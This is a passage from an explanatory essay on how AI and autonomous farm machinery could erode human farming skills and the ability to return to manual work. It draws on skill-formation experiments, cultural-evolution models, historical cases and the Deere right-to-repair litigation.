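Beginners have no skill to lose, so researchers look at how much they learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's figures, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others about two-thirds, and the AI group had not finished the exercises significantly faster.

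The gap was largest on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is probably how they learned. Anyone who might have to restart a food system would need to find out why parts of it don't work, so this is about the worst skill for them to lack.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered as much as whether they had it. Four programmers who had the AI do all the coding took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others also let the AI write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result; they took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are too small to prove much. The assistant was also a chat model that is now old, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which don't need a person to think up each question.

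In the first of their early trials, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter of them still did in the next trial, after explicit warnings. That is a bad sign for any plan that relies on people choosing to practise.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller effect in a larger sample. They ran randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In one, 585 people worked through fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the next three problems, people who had used it solved 71%, compared with 77% for the control group. In an earlier version of the experiment, the figures were 57% and 74%. That result is less reliable because the screening removed weak participants from the control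 group but let some through in the AI group, where the AI had answered for them.

Most of the harm was among people who had asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the harm. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles: people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available.

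None of this evidence shows a lasting loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes that point about several of these trials, including one by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI. Unrestricted AI improved their practice but hurt their later work without it, and a version that guided them through the problem largely avoided the harm. A gap of six percentage points on fractions after a quarter of an hour does not show that a country could become unable to plant wheat. The trials do support Bainbridge's claim that people learn a task by doing it and getting it wrong.

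*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a longer observational study, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite contests. One explanation is that these contests select for real skill, so people who had let AI do their practice never qualified. If so, a test without AI is valuable because it shows who has learned. People can inherit a farm, however, without first showing that they can plant it unaided.

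### Teaching

The evidence is thinnest on whether professions stop teaching skills once machines do the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains part of the reason. Data on AI use show a lot about how people apply skills they already have, but very little about whether the next generation is acquiring them. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper argues that current data would be poor at detecting an erosion of learning across society, not that AI is already causing one.

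A profession could look healthy for years after it stopped training people. Experienced workers would still do good work and catch the machine's mistakes. Employers would save money by not paying trainees to do work that a machine does faster, and each could reasonably hope to hire someone another employer had trained. Farming in rich countries is more exposed to this risk than most professions because its workforce is so old. But much of the teaching in farming happens within families, and parents may keep teaching skills that no employer would pay for.

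### Farmers who stopped choosing seed

Farmers were losing skills to their suppliers long before AI. In *Farmers Deskilled*, the historian Deborah Fitzgerald (1993) describes how this happened with hybrid corn in the American Midwest. Farmers had been choosing the best ears from their own crop to plant the next year, and many were good at it. Hybrid corn yielded more, but its seed did not breed true, so farmers had to buy new seed each year. They also couldn't tell much about a hybrid by looking at it, and came to depend on seed companies and other experts to tell them what to plant. In Iowa, hybrids went from less than a tenth of the corn in 1935 to more than nine-tenths in 1939.

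This was probably a good trade overall. Farmers got much better corn and kept nearly all their other skills. But in less than a decade they gave up the skill of choosing seed, which had let them do without a supplier. Fitzgerald's evidence is historical, and nobody measured how well farmers chose seed before or after.

In *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal* (2007), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone examines how cotton farmers in that district of southern India chose their seed. He found that their choices followed local fads. One village would favour a seed that the next ignored, then drop it a year or two later for no obvious agronomic reason. Farmers were copying their neighbours instead of learning from their own fields. This casts doubt on the view, held by enthusiasts for genetically modified cotton, that it spread rapidly because farmers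 had tried it and judged it better.

The farmers had good reason to copy their neighbours' seed choices. The market was full of seeds with confusing names and uncertain contents, new ones kept arriving, and one season's result depended heavily on rain and insects. By the time a farmer had learned anything about a seed, it might no longer be on sale. These problems started with ordinary hybrid cotton, before genetically modified cotton appeared. Copying can also be sensible because neighbours' fields provide information that a farmer's own fields don't. These farmers still knew how to grow cotton by hand.

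Neither case involved a machine taking over physical work, so they are weak evidence about driverless tractors, but they are better evidence about AI advice. A farmer who follows a recommendation from a model that changes every season, for reasons nobody can inspect, may get good results without learning anything from them, much like a Warangal farmer with a new packet of seed.

### Robotic milking and the skills that farmers gain

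Milking robots are the best case for studying how autonomy affects a farmer's skill, because many dairy farms already depend on them. Interview studies in Britain by Butler, Holloway and Bear (2012) and in the Netherlands by Driessen and Heutinck (2015) describe farmers who no longer handle every cow at every milking. These farmers learn to notice sick cows partly by reading the robots' records of each cow's visits and milk, and then go to look at the animals that seem to have a problem. Some also get more time to watch the herd.

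Interviews can show how farmers see their work, but not whether they could still milk the herd without robots. A farmer with good data may well catch illness earlier than one who relies on touch, but that advantage disappears when the data stop.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow expects farmers to spend more and more of their time managing IT systems. In an interview for Monash Lens' *What does the rise of AI in agriculture mean for the future*, he describes Australian farmers who sit in the cab with a laptop while the tractor drives itself. He offers no data on skills, but he worries that people will lose touch with the land. He also says robots should sometimes do jobs that humans could do, because some farm work is dangerous or miserable.

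In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen, who co-wrote the study of the accounting firm, argues that letting go of obsolete skills is necessary to benefit from automation. The harm comes when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to take over if the automation fails. By that standard, few farmers need to be able to plough with oxen as long as there are tractors that a person can drive, but a great many need to be able to set up and run those tractors.

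Some of the skills that farmers gain are more useful in a stoppage than others. Knowing how to read a robot's dashboard is no use without the robot. Knowing how sensors and controllers work could be very useful, because someone who understands them might get a machine running without its usual software. Farmers may end up better prepared than their parents were if they spend their days keeping unreliable robots running, but not if their robots never break down.

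### Which farming skills would fade first

Farmers would probably lose their judgement before their manual skills. Pilots kept their hand control better than their ability to work out what was happening, and older studies of skill decay suggest the same pattern. A farmer who has used autosteer for years would plant crooked rows without it for a day or two, then improve. Relearning when to plant, how deep to set the seed and how to tell what is wrong with a yellowing field would take longer, and the farmer might not discover a mistake until harvest.

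The skills most at risk are those that a machine already performs well and that farmers rarely need to check. One is setting up a combine, since the newest models adjust themselves as they work. Scouting for weeds and disease is almost as exposed, now that cameras on sprayers can do it. Choosing the day to plant or spray should last longer because farmers still make that decision, although AI advice could change this within a few years. Mechanical repair should last longest, since people still have to fix the machines.

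This order is an inference from other fields, and it would be fairly easy to check on farms. A dealer could supply self-adjusting combines to customers in random order. Every autumn, researchers could ask each farmer to set up a combine by hand and weigh the grain it leaves on the ground.

The order also matters less for newcomers, who might never learn any of these skills. In rich countries, that is probably the bigger danger. A farmer who learned by hand will keep a good deal of skill through years of automation and could recover more with practice, but the farm loses that skill when the farmer retires.

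## Can a whole society forget how to do something?

A society forgets a skill when the last people who have it die or retire before anyone has learned it from them. This has happened mostly in small, isolated groups. Large, well-connected societies have lost narrower skills, such as how to make one material in a warhead, and have recovered them with time and money. There is no clear case of a large society forgetting how to farm.

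### How skills pass on

Much practical skill is tacit, so people have to learn it from someone who is doing the work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that an art nobody can specify in detail "can be passed on only by example from master to apprentice". The apprentice even picks up rules the master doesn't know he follows. The economic historian Joel Mokyr adds that no set of instructions is ever complete, so readers need some practical skill to use a manual at all. A planter manual is much more useful to someone who has set up other planters than to someone who has never seen a planter.

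A driverless planter can keep planting skills from being passed on, even on a farm where one person is willing to teach them and another to learn, because neither of them does the planting.

### Henrich's model

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled how many learners a skill needs to survive. In his model, N people practise a skill such as making nets, and each learner tries to copy the best net-maker. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of those.

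Average skill changes from one generation to the next for two reasons:

- Copying the best person raises it. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. If its spread is β, the best of N people is on average β ln N above the mean.
- Errors in copying usually lower it. The most common copy falls short of the original by α. The lucky copies in the upper tail pull the average back up by βε, where ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

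Adding the two effects gives the change in average skill:

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens at a critical number of learners:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

The skill improves if there are more than N* learners and decays if there are fewer. The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to copy. N* is about 1,670 when the ratio is 8 and about 12,400 when it is 10. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies N* by about 2.7.

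A shrinking population therefore loses its hardest skills first and may keep improving its easy ones. The hard skills decay until they are simple enough for people to sustain. An inventive person may rediscover the better method, but it fades again because too few people copy it well. *Model 9*, an online tutorial that simulates Henrich's model, points out that small groups can also lose skills purely by chance.

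### A shrinking pool of farmers and mechanics

Suppose that setting up a combine by hand has a ratio of 8, and finding faults in one has a ratio of 10. Both ratios are invented. The table shows how much average skill would change per generation, in units of β.

| People learning the skill | Combine set-up (α/β = 8) | Fault-finding (α/β = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 10,000 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
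| 1,000 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

If the pool fell from 20,000 to 10,000, operators' skills would keep improving while mechanics' skills declined slightly each generation, perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice. At 1,000, both would decline. The pool consists of people who learn by watching and doing, so autonomous machines could shrink it even if no farms closed.

These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Nobody has measured α or β for a farming skill, and small errors in them greatly change the critical number. Halving β while α stays the same would raise the ratio from 8 to 16, and the critical number from 1,670 to about five million.

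The model also leaves out manuals, videos, colleges and manufacturers' training, all of which make copying more accurate. A mechanic in Kansas can watch one in Saskatchewan online, so the pool of people learning from one another may be much larger than the number of mechanics in either place. But standard machines running the same software may give people fewer ways to try doing a job, which would lower β and raise the number of learners needed to maintain the skill.

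In Henrich's model, the critical population size is the same even if people copy their parents most of the time and the best practitioner only sometimes, though skill rises or falls more slowly. This result holds only if children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents, which seems optimistic.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' whole toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

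Archaeological evidence suggests that the Tasmanians once had some of these skills and lost them. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, as the model predicts for easier skills. Henrich estimates that about 800 people on the island were learning any given skill. By his formula, that is enough to sustain skills with a ratio of up to about 7.3.

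Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians made sensible choices instead. Grease and ochre may have kept them warmer than clothing did, and seals may have been better food than fish. One researcher doubts that they ever fished, because the fish bones at Rocky Cape could have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder but otherwise similar, used nets, bows, bone tools and sewn clothing. The people of Tierra del Fuego also kept in contact with the mainland.

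The strongest criticism is of Henrich's model itself. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, by Vaesen and three co-authors (2016), argues that this model and a related one link population to culture only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with the evidence. *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), Leiden University's statement about the paper, includes the Tasmanian record in the conflicting evidence.

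Defenders of the theory reply that critics should have counted everyone who shared information, which can be far more people than one group contains. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody can count the people who learned from one another 8,000 years ago. Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Some studies of Pacific islands and food-producing societies find that larger populations have more complex tools, but other studies find no such link among hunter-gatherers.

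Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a shrinking pool of learners destroys skills. It is even weaker evidence that such losses cause famine, since the Tasmanians fed themselves for about ten thousand years after the island was cut off. But there were only a few thousand of them, and their simpler tools were enough. A modern country could not feed tens of millions of people with similarly simple farming methods.

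### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments can test the basic idea without archaeological evidence. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in each of 15 rounds. The nets earned more but were harder to make. Between rounds, students could see how well others had done and study one person's method step by step. Larger groups were less likely to let a design deteriorate, more likely to improve it, and more likely to keep both kinds of tool in use.

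A second team reached a similar result at about the same time. In *United We Improve*, Yong (2013) describes both experiments as showing that larger, more sociable groups are better at maintaining complex culture. The second team tested climbing knots. Experts trained the first learners, who taught the next group, and so on down a chain. Skill fell along every chain, but it fell less when learners could watch five people instead of one.

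These experiments are good evidence that having more people to copy helps. They don't show how many mechanics a country needs, because the groups were tiny and the tasks were short. The students also had no library, and nobody paid them just to preserve a skill.

### Canoes and kayaks

Some Pacific islanders lost the ability to make seaworthy canoes, though they almost certainly still needed them. Henrich cites the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who reported in 1912 that people in the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, had only flimsy bamboo rafts, though their ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands had also stopped making canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century, those on the largest island were relearning how, but their new canoes were cruder than the old ones and could not travel beyond the local islands. Wood was available throughout,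 so a shortage does not explain the loss. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is too thin to favour any particular model.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost several technologies and regained them decades later. *The Cultural Niche* (2011), by Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, describes how an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people in this small group, and their knowledge died with them. The survivors no longer had kayaks, bows and arrows or fishing spears, and their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep in heat. They could not hunt caribou or catch much fish, and their numbers fell. In the 1860s, Inuit from Baffin Island reached them and showed them how to make these things again. The new kayaks resembled the broad ones of Baffin Island more than the narrow ones used further south in Greenland, which suggests that the Polar Inuit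 copied the visitors' design rather than working it out themselves.

The epidemic may not explain all of this, because the explorer John Ross met the group in 1818 and reported that they already had no boats. Whatever caused the loss, the survivors had strong reasons to reinvent the kayak, yet they apparently went decades without doing so, until people who still made kayaks arrived.

If a country's autonomous farms stopped working, farmers from countries that still used simpler methods might help as the Baffin Islanders did. They could teach people to grow food with hand tools or small tractors, but they would be much less help with a combine whose controls had failed.

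### Remaking a lost material

Large modern societies have far more learners and far better records than these groups, yet they can still lose specialised skills. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the skills needed to make atomic bombs could be lost. The American weapons designers they interviewed said that, besides physics and computer programs, they needed judgement about which results to trust. They developed this judgement over years of working with older colleagues and seeing designs tested.

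MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned that if testing and design stopped for long enough, that judgement would die out. A later generation could still build a bomb, but the work would be more like inventing it again than following a recipe. The history of the bomb gives their argument some support. Britain took about five years after the war to build its first bomb, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American one.

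The United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that the government kept few records of the process when it made Fogbank in the 1980s. By 2000, when the government wanted to refurbish the warheads, almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left, and it had dismantled the production plant apart from a small pilot facility.

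The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, knew about the problem from the start. It planned to build a new plant, practise in the pilot facility and develop a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule, and the trouble had cost an extra $69 million:

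- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop the substitute
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited

Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that Fogbank didn't work properly without an impurity found in one of the original ingredients. Modern cleaning methods had removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s didn't know the impurity mattered, so even a complete record of what they knew would have left it out.

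Lost knowledge was only part of the trouble. GAO mostly blames poor management, including an unrealistic building schedule, a dispute over safety rules and too little use of the pilot facility. The plant opened a year late, which almost exactly matches the delay to the warhead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to press coverage that took the delay as a sign of wider technical decline. By May 2009, a government spokesman said all the issues with Fogbank had been resolved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*.

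Fogbank shows that a rich country with laboratories and a working economy can recover a lost process within a few years. Farming knowledge is also much more widely shared than a secret recipe. But the engineers who remade Fogbank had food, electricity and salaries during the years it took, while people trying to restart food production would have only until their stored food ran out.

### When nobody trains beginners

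Economists have begun to model how AI could stop experts from passing their skills on to novices. In Ide's model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. A novice who works for an expert ends up with exactly that expert's skill. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against what they will earn later, so they can get training only in exchange for their work. Machines that do junior work make that work less valuable.

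If each working expert trains n novices, output grows in the long run by a factor of n^θ per generation. The exponent θ is between 0 and 1, and is larger when outstanding experts are more common. Output grows because the best experts each train several successors, who gradually replace weaker experts.

Automating junior tasks raises output at once because machines do those tasks better. But the best experts then take on fewer novices, and the rest have to learn from weaker ones. In Ide's illustrative example, the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Output jumps by about 68%, then grows by about 10% per generation instead of 30%. After three generations, output is level with what it would have been without the new machines, and after that it falls behind.

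This is slower progress, and no skills are lost in the model as long as each expert trains more than one successor. The case more relevant to farming is when experts train fewer than one successor each on average, so some novices have nobody to learn from. If that average were 0.8, and nobody learned any other way, about half the original number of skilled farmers would be left after three generations. This may already be happening on farms in rich countries, since many old farmers have no successor. Driverless machines would give beginners even less to do.

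Ide also describes ways automation could help. If machines save experts time, each expert may be able to supervise more novices. Automating tasks from which novices learn nothing does no harm, and new kinds of work can create new places for beginners. The early evidence comes mainly from office work. Ide cites one study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment held up. Another study found a 16% relative fall in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Some other studies are more mixed, and the evidence doesn't yet show where the displaced beginners went.

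### When everyone asks the machine

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a different problem, in which people still have jobs but put less effort into learning. In the model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a wheat disease spreads, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as whether the disease has reached the north field, is about one person's situation.

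The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the paper, explains that people typically learn about their own situation and about the wider subject at the same time. A farmer who walks his fields to decide whether to spray also learns something about the disease, and other farmers benefit when he passes it on. He gains almost nothing from helping them, so he ignores their benefit when he decides how much to walk. If an AI tells him whether to spray, he walks less. His decision may well be better, but he adds less to what farmers as a group know.

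Meanwhile the world changes, and old knowledge goes out of date. The model measures general knowledge by its precision, X, and updates it each period:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + G) + Σ²

G is the new knowledge that people's effort produces, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. When people put in less effort, G shrinks and the next generation inherits less knowledge. Learning then becomes less rewarding, because in this model context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge to interpret it.

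Whether AI eliminates general knowledge depends on how sharply people cut their effort to learn when learning benefits them less. If this elasticity is below 4, AI reduces general knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. If it is above 4, knowledge can fall to zero, and it always does once the AI is accurate enough, however much people knew at the start.

The threshold of 4 comes from what happens when X is small. The changing world then destroys knowledge in proportion to X². The reward for learning shrinks with the square root of X, so people add knowledge in proportion to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is greater than 2, so the additions shrink faster than the losses as X falls. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about a third. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal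 of the model, points out that the original paper doesn't measure the actual elasticity, so full collapse is a possibility rather than a forecast.

The main version of the model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge, which is increasingly hard to sustain, according to the same appraisal. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, where some general knowledge survives even if people stop learning. Farm machines could plausibly supply a lot of this knowledge. Cameras on sprayers already scan millions of acres for weeds, and may come to record more about them than farmers ever noticed. This knowledge would solve the problem while the machines ran, but it would be little use in a stoppage if only the machines could apply it.

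Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and do not overlap, so no older people are around to teach. She argues that including them would change the model's main results on stability. Older farmers would probably slow the loss, since many teach their children and grandchildren without pay. But they can only teach what they have done themselves, and the first generation to spend a whole career with autonomous machines would have much less of this experience to pass on.

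## Why would farms find it hard to return to human work?

Even a farmer who had kept every skill would need a machine that a person can drive, or else animals or hand tools, to return to manual work. He would also need fuel or feed, suitable seed, people living near enough to help, and enough time left in the planting season. Farms have been giving up most of these for a century, usually for good reasons, and autonomous machines could remove some of what is left.

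### What a farm would need

The easiest return would be to mechanised farming with human drivers. At the moment this is usually simple, because the driverless kits for tillage and planting fit ordinary tractors that still have a seat and a steering wheel. But small field robots without a cab already exist, and if farmers stop using the seat, makers of bigger machines will have little reason to keep including it. Many farms own an old tractor with no computer, which would be very useful in a stoppage, but it is often too small to pull a modern planter and still needs diesel.

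Going back to draught animals would take years. American farms had roughly 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. A mare carries a foal for eleven months, and the foal can't do heavy work until it is about three. At their peak, the horses also needed about a quarter of American cropland for feed, so a full return would leave less land for growing people's food. Cuba went back to oxen in the 1990s, but it still had herds to breed from.

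Hand tools are easier to replace. A factory can make hoes quickly, and they keep for decades in a shed. But there would be too few people to use them. An acre was traditionally about as much land as one ploughman with a team of oxen could plough in a day. At that rate, ploughing the 2,000 acres that Pottinger planted with his driverless tractor would take 50 ploughmen and 50 teams about 40 days. The ploughmen would need houses and meals near the fields, but many farmhouses emptied and nearby towns shrank as farms merged.

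Whether a farm can supply its own seed depends on the crop. A farmer can save wheat from one harvest and sow it the next year. He can also sow grain saved from hybrid corn, but it yields much less than bought seed. Modern varieties of both crops do best with plenty of fertiliser and few weeds, so without herbicide someone has to clear the weeds with a hoe.

The time available to switch to human work depends on when the machines stop. Midwestern farmers plant most of their corn in late April and May, and planting much later reduces the yield. A stoppage in November would leave farms five months to find drivers and mend tractors, but they could lose most of a year's crop if the machines stopped in mid-April. A July stoppage would come after planting, and people would have until autumn to work out how to harvest the corn.

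### Increasing returns

A country could avoid much of this trouble if some of its farms kept the older methods, but those farms tend to disappear. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained why in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He modelled people choosing between two technologies with increasing returns, meaning that each improves as more people adopt it.

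In a simple version of the model, the value of a method to a farmer is

own preference + r × number of farmers already using it

where r is how much each extra user is worth to the others. Suppose a farmer would rather drive his own tractor, and this is worth $20,000 a year to him. Suppose also that r is $500 a year, because a method with more users has more mechanics and better-stocked dealers. (Both numbers are invented.) He will buy a driverless machine once its users outnumber the drivers by more than 40. Farmers who liked driverless machines in the first place are buying them too, so from then on every purchase adds to the lead.

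Which technology wins can depend on luck. If the first few dozen buyers happen to prefer driving, driven tractors could take the whole market instead of driverless ones. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives the example of railway gauges, where a railway gets more value from a gauge that more of its neighbours use, so a small early lead can grow.

Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo lock-in. In the same example, a tiny subsidy will keep the reluctant farmer driving when the lead is 40. When it is 400, the subsidy has to be at least $180,000 a year, because the driverless machine is worth that much more to him than the tractor he would otherwise prefer. Expectations can make lock-in worse, since a farmer who thinks his dealer will soon stop stocking parts for driven tractors has a good reason to switch while they are still available.

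Farm data and advice probably have stronger increasing returns than machinery. Arthur's theory became prominent when people saw that it fitted high-tech markets, according to a page on him at the Santa Fe Institute. In these markets, a technology that gets ahead gains users, which increases its advantage. An AI adviser that learns from more fields should give better advice, which attracts more farms. As independent agronomists lose clients and retire, a farmer who would rather ask a person may find nobody left to ask. He may also hesitate to leave a platform that holds fifteen years of his yield maps.

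A less widely used technology can survive increasing returns if the benefit of extra users levels off, perhaps once every county has a decent dealer. Amish farmers in Pennsylvania and Ohio still work with horses, and there are enough of them to support their own harness makers and equipment shops. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that markets rarely get stuck with a technology that people know to be worse, because someone can profit by moving users to the better one.

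That criticism matters less for farming, because autonomous machines may well be the better choice in every year that they work. Arthur's model is still relevant because a method that loses its users also loses its parts, mechanics and teachers, even if the method that replaced it was better.

### What a fallback is worth to one farm

A farm could keep a manual fallback as insurance. It might own an old tractor, store some seed and fuel, and spend a few days practising each spring. A farmer who considers only money will do this when the yearly cost is less than the chance of a stoppage multiplied by the loss it would cause.

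The figures below are illustrative. They are based on a fallback that costs $10,000 a year and would prevent the whole loss, and on a 0.1% chance of a stoppage each year.

| | The farm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a stoppage | $1 million | $50 million |
| Average loss per year | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Yearly cost of the fallback | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Worth keeping? | No | Yes |

The farm drops the fallback because it would be paying $10,000 to avoid an average loss of $1,000. For society, the same $10,000 prevents an average loss of $50,000, because a hungry family would value the missing food at far more than its usual price. The farmer would need to put the chance of a stoppage above 1% a year before the fallback paid for itself, but it is worth the cost to society at any chance above 0.02%.

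The prospect of high prices in a food shortage might not persuade a farmer to keep a fallback. At ten times the usual price, a farm that could still harvest would have about $10 million at stake, and the fallback would just break even. But the farmer might reasonably expect the government to cap prices or take the grain. He might also expect disaster payments if his crop failed, which would reduce his loss from having no fallback. And if the chance of a stoppage is 0.1% a year, he has only about a 3% chance of seeing one in a thirty-year career.

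Competition makes it harder for a farm to keep a fallback to human work. A farmer who pays for one has higher costs than his neighbours, and a lender like Pottinger's, who is already asking for savings, would probably ask him to give up the spare tractor first. Increasing returns add to the difficulty, because parts and mechanics for old machines become harder to find as other farms drop their fallbacks.

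The first fallbacks in a region would prevent much more hunger than the last, so the $50 million should not be multiplied by the number of farms. Society needs a fallback on enough farms, though not on all of them, and no individual farm has a reason to be one of the few that pay for one.

### How software blocks repairs

Mechanical repair will probably last longer than any other farm skill, but it is not much use if software blocks the repair. Farmers have complained about this since long before driverless tractors went on sale.

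A modern tractor contains electronic control units, small computers that run the engine and many other functions. If one fails at harvest, the mechanic first has to read the fault code stored in the tractor. Unbolting the faulty unit and fitting a new one may take an hour, but the new unit may not work until someone loads software onto it and registers it with that particular tractor, a step known as parts pairing. The mechanic may also have to calibrate the machine and clear the code. All of these steps except the physical replacement need a software tool made by the manufacturer.

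According to the US government's competition case against John Deere, the company kept the full version of its repair tool, Service ADVISOR, for authorised dealers. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* that farmers and independent mechanics could get a weaker version, Customer Service ADVISOR. It could not reprogram control units, did not offer full diagnostics and gave no access to Deere's database of known faults and fixes.

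A tractor can also stop working properly when nothing mechanical is broken. If its software detects a fault in the system that cleans the exhaust, it may reduce the engine's power, which farmers call "limp mode". Restoring full power can again require the manufacturer's tool.

### The case against Deere

Illinois, Minnesota and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Deere in January 2025, and three more states joined a month later, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* accuses Deere of leaving farmers "wholly reliant" on its dealers for decades. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the complaint alleges that farmers paid more and waited longer for repairs during planting and harvest, and cites internal documents in which Deere treated its repair restrictions as a way to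 sell more parts.

Deere called the lawsuit baseless and argued that it couldn't monopolise repairs because its dealers, not Deere itself, sell them, as Raza (2026) reports in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*. In June 2025, Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument and let the case continue because Deere controlled who got the tool. He also noted that farmers who knew about the restrictions when they bought a machine might not have realised how much these would matter over its lifetime. If so, buyers will tend to undervalue a machine they can repair themselves, and manufacturers will have less reason to make one.

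Deere has since reached two settlements. In one, in April 2026, it agreed to pay $99 million to settle a separate class action by farmers. More than 200,000 people could be eligible, and the judge will hold a hearing on the deal's fairness on 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). The Missouri farmer Jared Wilson has asked the court to delay the settlement's deadlines, Martin (2026) reports in *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*. Wilson checked the repair records of 13 farming operations, including his own, and alleges that they omit invoices, contain duplicates and list repairs to machines that the farmer had already sold. The court scheduled a hearing on his request for 4 December 2026.

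The second settlement, announced on 8 July 2026, would end the government's case. For ten years, Deere would have to give farmers and independent mechanics the same repair tools its dealers have. The order has no legal force until the judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending after announcing the settlement. Deere admits no wrongdoing but agreed to comply in the meantime.

The proposed *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) lists 27 functions that Deere must share, including pairing new control units, replacing engines and disabling electronic locks that prevent a repair. Most were due at once, and Deere has until 31 December 2026 to supply the rest. Offline diagnosis and reprogramming, one of the functions due later, matters most in a stoppage. Without it, a mechanic with the right part and software licence could still need an internet connection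 to make the tractor run.

FTC Chairman Ferguson points out in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) that Deere must consider what farmers can afford, so it can't offer its repair tools at a price nobody would pay. Deere must also share any new repair tool once more than half of its American dealer locations have it. Ferguson reasons that a tool so widely used is no longer experimental.

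These are real gains, and they should help keep repair skills alive by giving more people a chance to practise. For a manual fallback, they have several gaps:

- Deere can provide the tools by subscription, and one of the listed functions is checking a user's credentials. If the login servers failed, some mechanics might be unable to get in.
- The order covers owners and mechanics in the United States, so a Brazilian soybean farmer gains nothing from it directly.
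- It lasts for ten years unless Deere breaks its terms, while a well-kept tractor can last for thirty.
- Some repairs on a few models have to wait for the approval of another company that makes the engines. The order keeps that company's name secret.

### Repair laws

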